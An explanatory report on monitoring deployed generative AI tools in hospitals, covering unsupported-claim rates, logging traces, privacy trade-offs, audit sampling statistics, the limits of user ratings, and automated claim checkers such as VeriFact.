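# Monitoring deployed generative AI: unsupported claims, source failures, subgroup performance and use outside approved scope

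## What monitoring a deployed language-model tool means

Monitoring a deployed language-model tool means repeatedly measuring how it performs after people start relying on it at work. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Hospitals, law firms, newsrooms, banks and government offices use such models to search files, summarise documents and draft text. An organisation that adopts one (the deployer) usually tests it first and then approves it for a stated purpose. The deployer monitors the tool to find out whether that approval still makes sense a month or a year later.

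### What the tool does and what an approval fixes

A language model by itself has only the information it learned in training, which does not include a patient's blood test from yesterday. Workplace tools therefore usually add retrieval, a step in which software fetches documents or records and passes them to the model with the user's request. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ChatEHR, the assistant that Stanford Medicine built into its electronic health record. A clinician opens a patient's chart, chooses which kinds of data to include and over what period, and types a question. The software assembles that part of the record, picks a model that suits the amount of text, and splits the text into chunks if it is too long for the model to process at once. The model then writes an answer.

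*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a similar assistant at Duke University's health system that searches the record in several steps and attaches a citation to each claim. A claim is one statement in an answer that someone could check separately, such as the date a patient started a drug. A claim is unsupported if the evidence that should support it does not, even if the claim is true.

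An approval defines the tool's scope, meaning the users, subjects, tasks and conditions for which the organisation has cleared it. Scout answers questions about one patient at a time and does not diagnose or recommend treatment. When Duke opened it across the health system in July 2026, 8,306 accounts became eligible. These belonged to physicians and several other kinds of practitioner, but not to registered nurses, and each user had to complete a short course before using the tool. An approval also applies to a particular version, which consists of the model, its standing instructions, its retrieval settings and the data it can reach. If any of these changes, the organisation is running a slightly different tool from the one it tested.

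Monitoring also needs a baseline, the performance measured at approval. Before ChatEHR's general release, Stanford's team examined 447 summaries from a pilot in July 2025 and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Hospital leaders saw the pilot's results in August and allowed the release. Shah and colleagues then applied the same method to 719 summaries from September to December and found an average of 2.33. This is roughly what the hospital had accepted, though it might look alarming without the earlier figure for comparison.

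### Why testing before release cannot settle later performance

Scout has had more testing than most tools. A randomised trial in seven specialties, which ended in December 2025, found that it cut task time by 37.6% and met preset accuracy criteria. A manual check of 187 of its claims found no fabricated content, though this is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6% of claims.

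Two defects came to light afterwards. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only people who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. In May, Duke's team found that a retrieval component could, rarely, fail partway through a task and leave Scout with no evidence when it wrote its answer. The team corrected both defects, and no affected discharge summary had reached a patient's chart. Neither defect contradicts the trial, because a fault that is rare or confined to one kind of task can easily be absent from 187 claims.

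The requests are a larger difficulty, because users ask for things that no tester thought of. Stanford's logs contained 849 clusters of medical tasks. Of the twenty most common, only ten matched a task in MedHELM, the collection of medical tests that had guided the choice of models. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues counted 46,485 distinct prompts among 80,465 tasks. They used a language model to sort the prompts, and 14.7% of tasks fell into a category that covers calculations, risk assessments and recommendations. In another 682 tasks, or 0.8%, users asked for a message to a patient or other outside party. A test set of tidy look-up questions would reveal little about how well a tool handles either kind of task.

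People's questions are also less clear than test prompts. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a test that assumed a single clear prompt containing all the relevant information. When patients used the models in conversation, performance dropped to 34% and 44% on the two results reported. Trained staff may well do better than patients, so the drop may not be as large for a hospital tool, but testing that tool with single, complete prompts relies on the same assumption.

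Language models can give different answers to the same request because they usually select words partly at random. One correct answer to a test question is therefore weak evidence that the next hundred answers to it will be correct.

The tool also changes while in use. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window, partly to reduce costs. Almost a third of tasks used the old option in May. Users could still enter earlier dates by hand, but those who didn't would get answers based on less of the record. Outside suppliers also update and withdraw models on their own schedules, so Stanford reruns its test sets for fixed, repeated tasks whenever a model changes. Such change is called drift, and it can also come from changes in the patients, records or users.

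Perhaps the most awkward problem is that no later event shows whether a language model's summary was correct. If a program predicts which patients will return to hospital within thirty days, the hospital can wait thirty days and count how many did. To check a summary, someone has to compare it with the record.

User ratings are not enough to monitor a deployed tool. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,729 interactions with an assistant inside an academic medical centre's record system. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. Residents used the tool often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more readily. A thumbs-down may also mean only that a correct answer was too long or in the wrong format, and users can't report invented details they don't notice.

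### NIST's account of monitoring

The broadest attempt to describe the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published it in March as AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, made after a system has gone into at least partial operation. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes measuring how many firms use AI or how AI affects employment.

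The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a review of published work. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

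| NIST category | What it measures | Examples in a hospital record tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Unsupported claims, missing or outdated sources, performance by subgroup, drift |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Unreachable databases, timeouts, slow answers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether clinicians check and correct answers before using them |
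| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract another patient's data |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Use outside the approved scope |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Harm that falls more heavily on some groups of patients |

NIST defines the categories in general terms, so the hospital examples apply its definitions to specific cases, and some could fit in more than one row. An unreachable laboratory database is an operational fault. If the database instead promptly returns last year's result, infrastructure monitoring shows no problem, and someone has to check the answer to find the fault. Subgroup performance is functionality measured separately for a set of people defined in advance, but workshop participants raised the question of unequal harm under large-scale impacts. Out-of-scope use, such as a hurried doctor asking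 for treatment advice, is a compliance matter. Deliberate misuse also belongs under security.

The report's participants described a lack of standards to monitor against and knew of no vetted tools. One remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They had trouble setting baselines and deciding how large a change in results should prompt action, and they lacked reliable reference answers. Measures that suit one use often do not suit another, which makes common tools hard to build. The logs that monitoring needs may also contain information that privacy rules protect.

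This is evidence of what practitioners found difficult in spring 2025. Rao and colleagues did not test monitoring methods against one another, and their review only covered papers released by June 2025. Hospitals have since published much more detail about their programmes, but the central complaint still seems valid. For example, Duke now requires more evidence before a saved prompt can be shared with more users, including a success rate above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance for a small trial group. Its team acknowledges that nobody has independently validated those thresholds.

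### How monitoring differs from testing, blocking and incident reporting

Testing before release checks whether a tool is good enough to use, and monitoring checks whether it remains good enough for the people who use it and the things they ask. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written largely by Google staff, separates tests of the underlying model, tests of the finished product and monitoring after release. The same techniques can serve all three. Stanford's test sets, for example, help to decide whether a fixed task goes live and later help to show whether it has deteriorated. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also doubt that waiting for complaints or serious events alone will be enough, which fits the thin and uneven feedback that Unell and colleagues found.

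Real-time blocking acts on a single answer before the user sees it. After the retrieval fault in May, Duke moved Scout's evidence check to immediately before the final answer, so that it runs even if an earlier step has failed. A blocker can also act before the model writes anything. Unell and colleagues trained a program to predict whether the user would reject an answer, based on the question, the user's role and department, and the model in use. Given one rejected and one accepted request, it ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be useful for deciding when to add a warning, but the program would still miss many answers that users reject and flag many that they accept. Monitoring measures how many bad answers get past a blocker and how many good ones it stops.

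Incident reporting starts from an event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines it as formal notification to a designated government body or authority; the law determines who must notify whom. Many hospitals also have internal channels for reporting errors. An incident report can describe one failure in detail, but it cannot give the rate of failure, because nobody reports correct answers or errors that went unnoticed. Monitoring and incident reporting support each other. Auditors can use a reported error to decide what to look for, and stored records to find who else received the same faulty output. NIST has not finished connecting the two activities. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on incidents involving what it terms "super intelligence", still lists monitoring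 and evidence collection as future work.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, a large hospital has a record assistant that gives 20,000 answers a month. The hospital has approved it for clinicians to use in finding and summarising information in adult inpatients' records, but not in recommending treatment or writing to patients. Questions about a child's record and requests for a letter to a patient's family are out of scope, even if the tool answers them well.

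Reviewers and auditors both check the tool's output. A reviewer is a clinician who reads an answer before using it at work. An auditor grades answers for the monitoring programme. Each month, the hospital's auditors compare 500 randomly selected answers with the patient records. At baseline, 2.6% of answers contain a serious unsupported claim, which is one that could change a patient's care.

That rate corresponds to 13 bad answers in a sample of 500 and about 520 across the whole month. The auditors read only one answer in forty, so they never see most of the bad ones. The number in the sample will also vary by a few from month to month by chance, even if the tool has not changed.

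A deployed tool can generate thousands of responses a month. ChatEHR produced 23,633 answers in its first twelve weeks of general release. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a hospital assistant that handled 14,910 conversations in five months.

The error rate needs more care because published figures count different things. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studied a tool used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found hallucinations, meaning invented or garbled content, in 3.4% of encounters. That is close to the invented hospital's 2.6%, although the Kenyan tool gave advice on care and the physicians counted hallucinations of any severity. Stanford's figure of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary is harder to compare, because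 Stanford counted claims rather than answers, included minor errors as well as serious ones, and looked only at summaries, which pack many claims into one answer. The same tool could score 2.33 on Stanford's measure and 2.6% on the hospital's. The hospital therefore has to record, next to its 2.6%, what counted as an answer, what counted as serious, and who did the grading. If any of these changes later, the rate can change even if the tool hasn't.

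## What to record and which answers to check

An auditor may compare an answer with the patient's record weeks after a clinician asked the question. By then the record has new entries, and the supplier may have updated the model. To judge the answer fairly, the auditor needs a trace, which is a stored log of one interaction from the request to what the user did with the output. The hospital also has to choose which 500 of its 20,000 monthly answers the auditors read, and a poor choice can make their results useless for describing the whole month.

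### What a usable trace contains

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, proposed a common format for such records, called MedLog. It creates a record each time someone or something calls a model, with fields for times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate material such as retrieved documents, the output, later outcomes and feedback. A version for the hospital's record assistant could look like this:

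| Field | What the hospital stores | What it cannot work out later without the field |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact words and any earlier turns | Whether the question was in scope and the answer addressed it |
| User | Role and department | Whether a problem affects only some users |
| Patient | A coded identifier | Whose care a faulty answer may have affected |
| Retrieved items | Each document or result, its version and the time of retrieval | Whether the model misread good evidence or never received it |
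| Model and instructions | Model version, prompt version and retrieval settings | Whether a change to the tool caused a rise in errors |
| Output and citations | The text the user saw and the passage behind each citation | Whether a claim lacked support or only had a bad citation |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted, edited or discarded | Whether an error reached the patient's chart |
| Times and identifiers | Start and end of each step, under one shared number | Which step failed, and how many requests got no answer |

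Suppose an answer gives last month's kidney test as the latest one. If the trace shows that the model also received yesterday's result, the model failed to use it. If the model received only last month's result, retrieval failed, and a better model would not help.

Recording when data was collected matters as much as recording what it contained. At an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged BEACON, a program that predicts organ failure from bedside and laboratory data. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. A clinician could easily have read the falling score as good news. The team found the problem because it could compare each prediction with the age of the data behind it. BEACON is not a language model, but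 a similar risk arises when an AI assistant summarises old results.

Version numbers can be hard to collect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical health system that has to review follow-up plans drafted by an assistant. The reviewers need to know which version was running at each affected visit, which prompt templates and settings it used, and how these changed. In many real deployments, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, development logs and email threads. Rao and colleagues reported that participants in the NIST workshops also had trouble with logging when a system's parts run on separate infrastructure. The records from each part can be joined if they all carry the same number for a given interaction.

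MedLog starts a record when the call to the model begins and adds the rest of the data as it arrives, so a record exists even if the model never answers. A hospital that logs only finished answers would omit every timeout from its figures.

### What privacy protection costs

A full trace contains a copy of part of a medical record and an account of what a clinician did. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting it like the medical record, with role-based access and a log of who has viewed it. This can slow down repairs, for example if the engineer who has to fix retrieval isn't allowed to read the note that the tool missed.

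Hospitals can reduce the amount of sensitive text in their monitoring records by storing pointers to documents instead of copies. In the Bern team's system, each MedLog record points to cells in the hospital's database. But if a doctor later corrects a note, an auditor who follows the pointer may read a version the model never received. The hospital therefore needs either a database that keeps old versions or frozen copies of the evidence for the answers it plans to audit.

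Deleting detailed records early also reduces the risk. Noori and colleagues suggest recording full traces during pilots and after major updates, then detailed traces for only a random or high-risk portion of interactions. They also suggest keeping summaries longer than the detailed traces. But if the hospital deletes retrieved text after 90 days and discovers a rare retrieval fault after six months, it cannot identify everyone who received an affected answer. It can at least draw its random audit sample before deleting anything.

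De-identification removes names and other details that point to a person. The software can fail badly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a program trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Removing every name may still not be enough, because a specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer, as *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) points out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that language models have also made it much easier to match pseudonymous people online from what they write.

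Removing more detail from traces protects patients better but makes auditing harder. If an answer gives the date a patient started a drug and the redacted note has no dates, nobody can check the claim. Auditors who compare answers with records therefore need identifiable traces, with tight rules on who can access them. De-identified copies suit outside researchers with broader questions.

Aggregate analysis goes further by having a model read the conversations and showing people only grouped results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that does this. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data. In 2026, three outside research groups used the tool, by then called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations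 each. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) reports that wrong categories were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A hospital could use this method to estimate how many requests concern treatment, but it would still need people to check whether the answers were right.

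Summaries of grouped conversations can also leak private details. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped and summarised them. Summaries that quoted examples leaked a planted string from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. The leaks stopped when Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed text that looked like an identifier. This result overstates how well the defence works, because some of the patterns used to remove text were written to match the planted strings.

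The defence also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. This is a serious loss for monitoring, because a new and unexpected use of a tool starts out as a small group. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's rules of thumb with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Such methods usually add random noise, which again distorts small groups the most.

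### What 500 random answers can show

In a simple random sample, every answer from the month has the same chance of selection. For the hospital's 13 bad answers in 500, or 2.6%, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5% to 4.4%. That is about 300 to 880 bad answers in 20,000. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

Auditing four times as many answers roughly halves the width of the interval. With 52 bad answers among 2,000, the rate would still be 2.6%, but the interval would narrow to about 2.0% to 3.4%. A separate estimate for a small group of patients requires a large enough sample from that group alone.

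The true error rate may also be above zero when a sample contains no errors. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, the "rule of three". For the 187 Scout claims without a fabrication, the limit is 3/187, or 1.6%.

That calculation treats the claims as independent, which is a generous assumption. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues took all 187 claims from outputs about five patients, about 37 per patient. Claims in one output rest on the same record and the same search, so one failed search could make many of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per output and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Nobody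 has measured ρ for Scout. If it were 0.1, the 187 claims would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 7%. If ρ were 1, all the claims in an output would be right or wrong together, so the sample would be equivalent to five independent claims and the true rate could be as high as 45%.

The finding is also narrow. The evaluators did find six unsupported claims among the 187. Some relied on outdated information or put a symptom in the wrong category, and two were true but lacked a proper citation. The outputs came from the trial's set tasks, not from clinicians' own requests.

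The same issue affects MedLog's records on a larger scale, because the 223,840 records from Bern came from only 212 patients. To calculate several of their intervals, Noori and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of whole patients, keeping each patient's records together, and measured how much the results varied. The hospital can resample whole answers in the same way. Auditors with time to check more claims will usually learn more by opening another answer than by checking every minor detail of the current one.

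### Choosing answers by group or by risk

Stratified sampling divides the month's answers into groups, such as departments or types of task, and draws a random sample from each. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the answers, the overall error rate needs no correction. Stratifying ensures that the sample includes small groups, but it makes the overall rate more precise only if error rates differ between groups.

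In risk-based sampling, auditors check a larger share of the answers that seem likely to contain errors. Suppose the hospital has a score that marks 2,000 of the 20,000 answers as high risk, perhaps because they involve dose calculations or very long records. The auditors read 250 high-risk answers and find 29 bad ones. They also read 250 of the other 18,000 and find 4. In total, 33 of the 500 answers are bad, or 6.6%, although the tool is no worse than before. The rate is higher because high-risk answers make up half of the sample but only 10% of the month's answers.

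The remedy is to count each audited answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of answers in the month, and the sum runs over the audited answers. The value zᵢ is 1 if answer i is bad and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is that answer's chance of entering the sample. A high-risk answer had a chance of 250 in 2,000, so it represents 8 answers. Any other answer had a chance of 250 in 18,000, so it represents 72. The estimate is (29 × 8 + 4 × 72) / 20,000 = 520 / 20,000, which is again 2.6%.

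The auditors have found 33 bad answers to study instead of 13, but they have not measured the error rate more precisely. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is about 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.71 for a simple random sample of 500. This is because the estimate depends heavily on the four low-risk errors. A fifth would raise it by 0.36 points, while another high-risk error would add only 0.04. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also warns that reweighted estimates vary widely when a few failures carry most of the weight. Reading about 110 high-risk answers and 390 others would reduce the standard error to 0.65 points, but the hospital would need rough estimates of both error rates beforehand.

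How much a risk score helps depends on how well it predicts errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests a method that divides cases into groups and then favours risky cases within each group. On images of handwritten digits, checking 100 cases chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as checking 900 random ones would. On breast cancer data with 50 checked cases, choosing by risk alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups did modestly better than random. On another set of digits, risk alone did better than the combination. These tests used programs that choose a label from a fixed list, so the gains may be quite different for written answers.

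Reweighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being selected. If the auditors read only high-risk answers, they cannot tell whether the other 18,000 contain no errors or thousands. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes ordinary random draws with risk-based ones, so every answer can be selected and none gets an enormous weight. If the hospital draws 250 of its 500 answers at random from the whole month, each audited answer represents at most 80 answers.

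A log review can find faults to fix without estimating how often they occur. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose team checked its logs every week for missed emergencies, retrieval problems and calculation errors. The team first removed greetings and duplicates, and it changed the procedure as new kinds of failure appeared. It did not use the review to estimate an overall accuracy or safety rate. The hospital can run a similar review alongside its random audit, provided it keeps the two sets of results separate.

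### Why user ratings are a poor sample

Ratings collected during use can't be weighted like a sample, because the weighting formula requires each answer's chance of being rated. Nobody knows that chance, and it may depend on whether the answer was good.

For example, suppose users of the hospital's assistant rate 10% of the bad answers and 1.4% of the good ones. They would rate 52 bad answers and about 273 good ones, or 1.6% of all answers, the same share that Unell and colleagues found. But 16% of the rated answers would be bad, six times the true rate. If users failed to notice most of the errors, their ratings could instead understate the true rate. Participants in the NIST workshops expected automatic requests for feedback to draw replies mainly from unhappy people. In Scout's pilot, users rated 277 of 6,641 interactions, and low ratings often also served as fault reports.

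The mix of staff who rate answers is also skewed. Unell and colleagues had 878 rated requests after removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests. Registered nurses supplied 189 of these, while residents, who used the tool heavily, supplied only 21. A change in which staff submit ratings could shift the average rating even if the answers stayed the same.

Users had rejected a third of the 878 answers, but that does not mean a third were wrong. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some of the physicians complained of false or missing information. The nurse practitioners may have needed only a broad summary, or they may have missed mistakes. The ratings are not enough to tell which.

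The program that Unell and colleagues built to predict rejections supports the same conclusion. They tested it on 19 weeks of new ratings, retraining it each week. Its AUROC, the ranking score of about 72% mentioned earlier, was 0.719 (95% interval 0.670 to 0.767). A version that used only the person's role, the department and the language model scored 0.715, while one that used only the question scored 0.618. Much of what the program learned was therefore which people tend to reject answers, and from which models.

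The score's usefulness depends on the cut-off. At a strict setting, it flagged 25 of the 427 test requests, 22 of which users had rejected, but it missed another 146 rejections. At a loose setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 accepted answers. A hospital could still use such a score to make some answers more likely to be audited, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection and lets the auditors decide what counts as an error.

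## Finding claims that the evidence does not support

The hospital's auditors now have 500 randomly chosen answers, each with its trace. To calculate an error rate, they have to decide what evidence an answer should match and how closely. A summary may contain dozens of statements, most of them correct, so auditors and automatic checkers usually judge each claim separately.

### What makes a claim unsupported

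A claim is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it, as when a summary gives a blood result of 5.0 and the record has 3.5, or if the evidence does not address it, as when a summary mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the record. Shah and colleagues call a contradicted claim an inaccuracy and an unaddressed one a hallucination, but many researchers use "hallucination" for both. Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* and found no agreed definition, which makes published rates hard to compare.

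An unsupported claim can still be true. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* applied an automatic check to summaries of cancer research and reported hallucination rates of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries by a language model. The experts had probably added correct explanations for lay readers that were not in the source. The two sets of summaries also came from different collections, so these figures don't show that the model was more accurate.

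The verdict also depends on what the auditor compares the claim with. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes in May that a patient takes 5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day. The same sentence can pass one test and fail two others:

| Compared with | What the auditor finds | Verdict on "5 mg twice a day" |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved text | A clinic letter from March gives this dose | Supported |
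| The full record | A note from April reduces the dose to 2.5 mg | Contradicted |
| The outside world | The patient stopped taking the drug in late April and told nobody | False |

Comparing the answer with the retrieved text would show no error by the model, because retrieval missed the April note. But a clinician who relies on the answer will still have the wrong dose, so the hospital's 2.6% figure is based on comparing answers with the full record. The record is also wrong, but auditors would have to talk to the patient to find that out, and they can't do that for every claim.

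### Splitting the text and finding the evidence

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker that Stanford later adapted for ChatEHR. It takes a text about a patient, splits it into claims, searches the record for evidence on each one, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. To see how this works, take a summary of the same patient's stay:

> The patient, a 71-year-old woman, came into hospital on 3 May with pneumonia. She received doxycycline and oxygen, and her fever settled. She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation. She lives alone.

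These four sentences contain ten claims. The third sentence has two, the dose and the reason for taking the drug. Chung and colleagues divided the same texts both ways, into 4,182 sentences and into 9,108 single-fact claims. Sentences are awkward to grade because one sentence can combine a correct fact with a wrong one and still get a single verdict. Clinicians' own notes also contain fragments, instructions and questions, which are neither true nor false. These made up 19.8% of the sentences from those notes, but only 0.4% of the single-fact claims.

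Splitting can also create errors that were not in the text. In one summary, a chest X-ray, CT scans, a heart ultrasound and other tests together showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The software turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. A heart ultrasound can't show that, so a checker could mark the summary down for a claim it didn't contain.

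Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "Her fever settled" should become "The patient's fever settled during the May admission", or the checker may match it with a fever from last year. This rewriting can drop a word such as "possible" or attach a fact to the wrong person. A note that the patient's mother had bowel cancer might become a claim that the patient had it. *VERGE* (2026), a system that searches clinical notes for symptoms of bowel cancer in younger adults, has a separate test for family history claims, which pass only if they concern a biological relative and the right type of cancer.

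VeriFact also breaks the record into short facts and retrieves those most relevant to each claim as evidence. The number of facts it retrieved affected its accuracy more than any other setting. Its agreement with clinicians was still improving at 50 facts per claim, the most the team's hardware allowed. VeriFact also did better when it searched the whole record rather than only the current admission. In the apixaban example, a checker that retrieves the March letter but misses the April note will repeat the assistant's mistake and accept the wrong dose. A checker that misses the only note supporting a correct claim will wrongly flag that claim.

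Negative claims are harder to check. If the assistant writes that a patient has no drug allergies, a search for evidence may find nothing because the patient has none, or because the search failed. VERGE accepts a negative claim unless it finds evidence for the opposite. This is sensible when notes rarely list every symptom a patient lacks, but if the search misses a recorded allergy, VERGE will wrongly accept the claim that the patient has none.

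### Judging support and severity

VeriFact labels a claim "Supported" if the record confirms all of it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or confirms only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes showed that staff had inserted it for a procedure. The patient had both septic shock and a breathing tube, but the record did not link them.

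A checker needs explicit rules for close cases. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) make certainty part of the claim, so a diagnosis stated as definite contradicts a note that only raises it as a possibility. A claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as not addressed, even if it is plausible.

Whether an inferred claim counts as supported is less settled. Suppose the record gives a potassium level of 2.9 and the summary mentions low potassium. Any doctor would accept this, but a checker that strictly applied Stanford's instructions for ChatEHR might flag it, because they exclude facts that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge. Chung and colleagues, by contrast, list the ability to handle claims that need clinical interpretation among VeriFact's strengths. Switching from a strict rule to a lenient one would lower a hospital's measured error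 rate.

Checking only for an exact quotation in the notes can be too lenient, because the quoted text may concern another person or a symptom the patient denied. VERGE therefore checks separately whether the quoted text is in the note and whether it justifies the clinical claim.

Doses, dates and grades of disease need particular care, because a serious mistake may change only one word or digit. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that uses no language model and runs separate tests for numbers, negation and time. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, 89% of its positive verdicts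 were right (precision 0.89), and it found 82% of the claims that should have received one (recall 0.82).

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling these, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The majority label usually became the reference answer, and other physicians decided the label when all three clinicians disagreed.

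On single-fact claims from the model's summaries, the clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact's verdicts matched the reference answer up to 88.8% of the time. On whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFact, because the reference answer is a majority vote, which removes many individual errors, while a comparison between two clinicians includes the errors of both.

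These figures are high largely because most claims were supported and easy to agree on. When at least one clinician had chosen "Not Supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. This selection lowers the figure because it excludes every statement that all three clinicians called supported. Even so, agreement corrected for chance was only between 0.00 and 0.09, where zero is what guessing would produce. Clinicians therefore disagree most about the claims that an error rate counts. Two of the hospital's auditors should grade each suspected error independently, and the hospital should record how they settle disagreements.

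Many of VeriFact's disagreements with clinicians were over whether a claim was "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged the two labels, agreement on the clinicians' summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. A hospital that only needs to know whether a claim has support can also merge them, but it will lose a clue about what went wrong.

VeriFact did worse on the clinicians' summaries than on the model's because clinicians knew things that were not in the available notes, such as what a patient had told them at the bedside. The same problem will arise if a doctor adds such details to an assistant's draft, so the hospital should check the output stored in the trace rather than the edited version in the patient's chart.

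Auditors also have to grade how serious each error is. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Stanford's checker rates each summary as a whole on a five-level scale, from no harm to death, based on the worst harm it could cause. This rating helps to decide which summaries a person should read first, but it doesn't show which claim caused the concern or whether there were several. Severity is also easy to neglect. In a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only one study analysed the risks to patients.

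### How one summary gives several error rates

Suppose the record shows that the patient in the example arrived on 4 May, not 3 May, and that her apixaban dose is 2.5 mg. The auditors grade the date as a minor error and the dose as a serious one. They can then calculate three rates:

rate per claim = unsupported claims / all claims

rate per answer = answers with at least one unsupported claim / all answers

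severity-weighted rate = sum of the weights of unsupported claims / all claims

If a minor error has a weight of 0.1 and a serious one a weight of 1, the results for this summary are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Per sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Per answer | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Severity-weighted | (0.1 + 1) / 10 | 0.11 |

If the wrong dose had been a minor error, the weighted rate would have been 0.02 and the other results would have stayed the same. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the hospital should choose them before it sees the results. Its 2.6% is a rate per answer that counts only serious errors, so a summary with five serious errors adds no more to it than a summary with one.

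The rate per answer also rises with the answer's length. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, the probability that an answer with k claims contains at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for ten claims and 33% for forty. A tool that starts to write longer summaries will therefore look worse on this measure even if each claim is as reliable as before.

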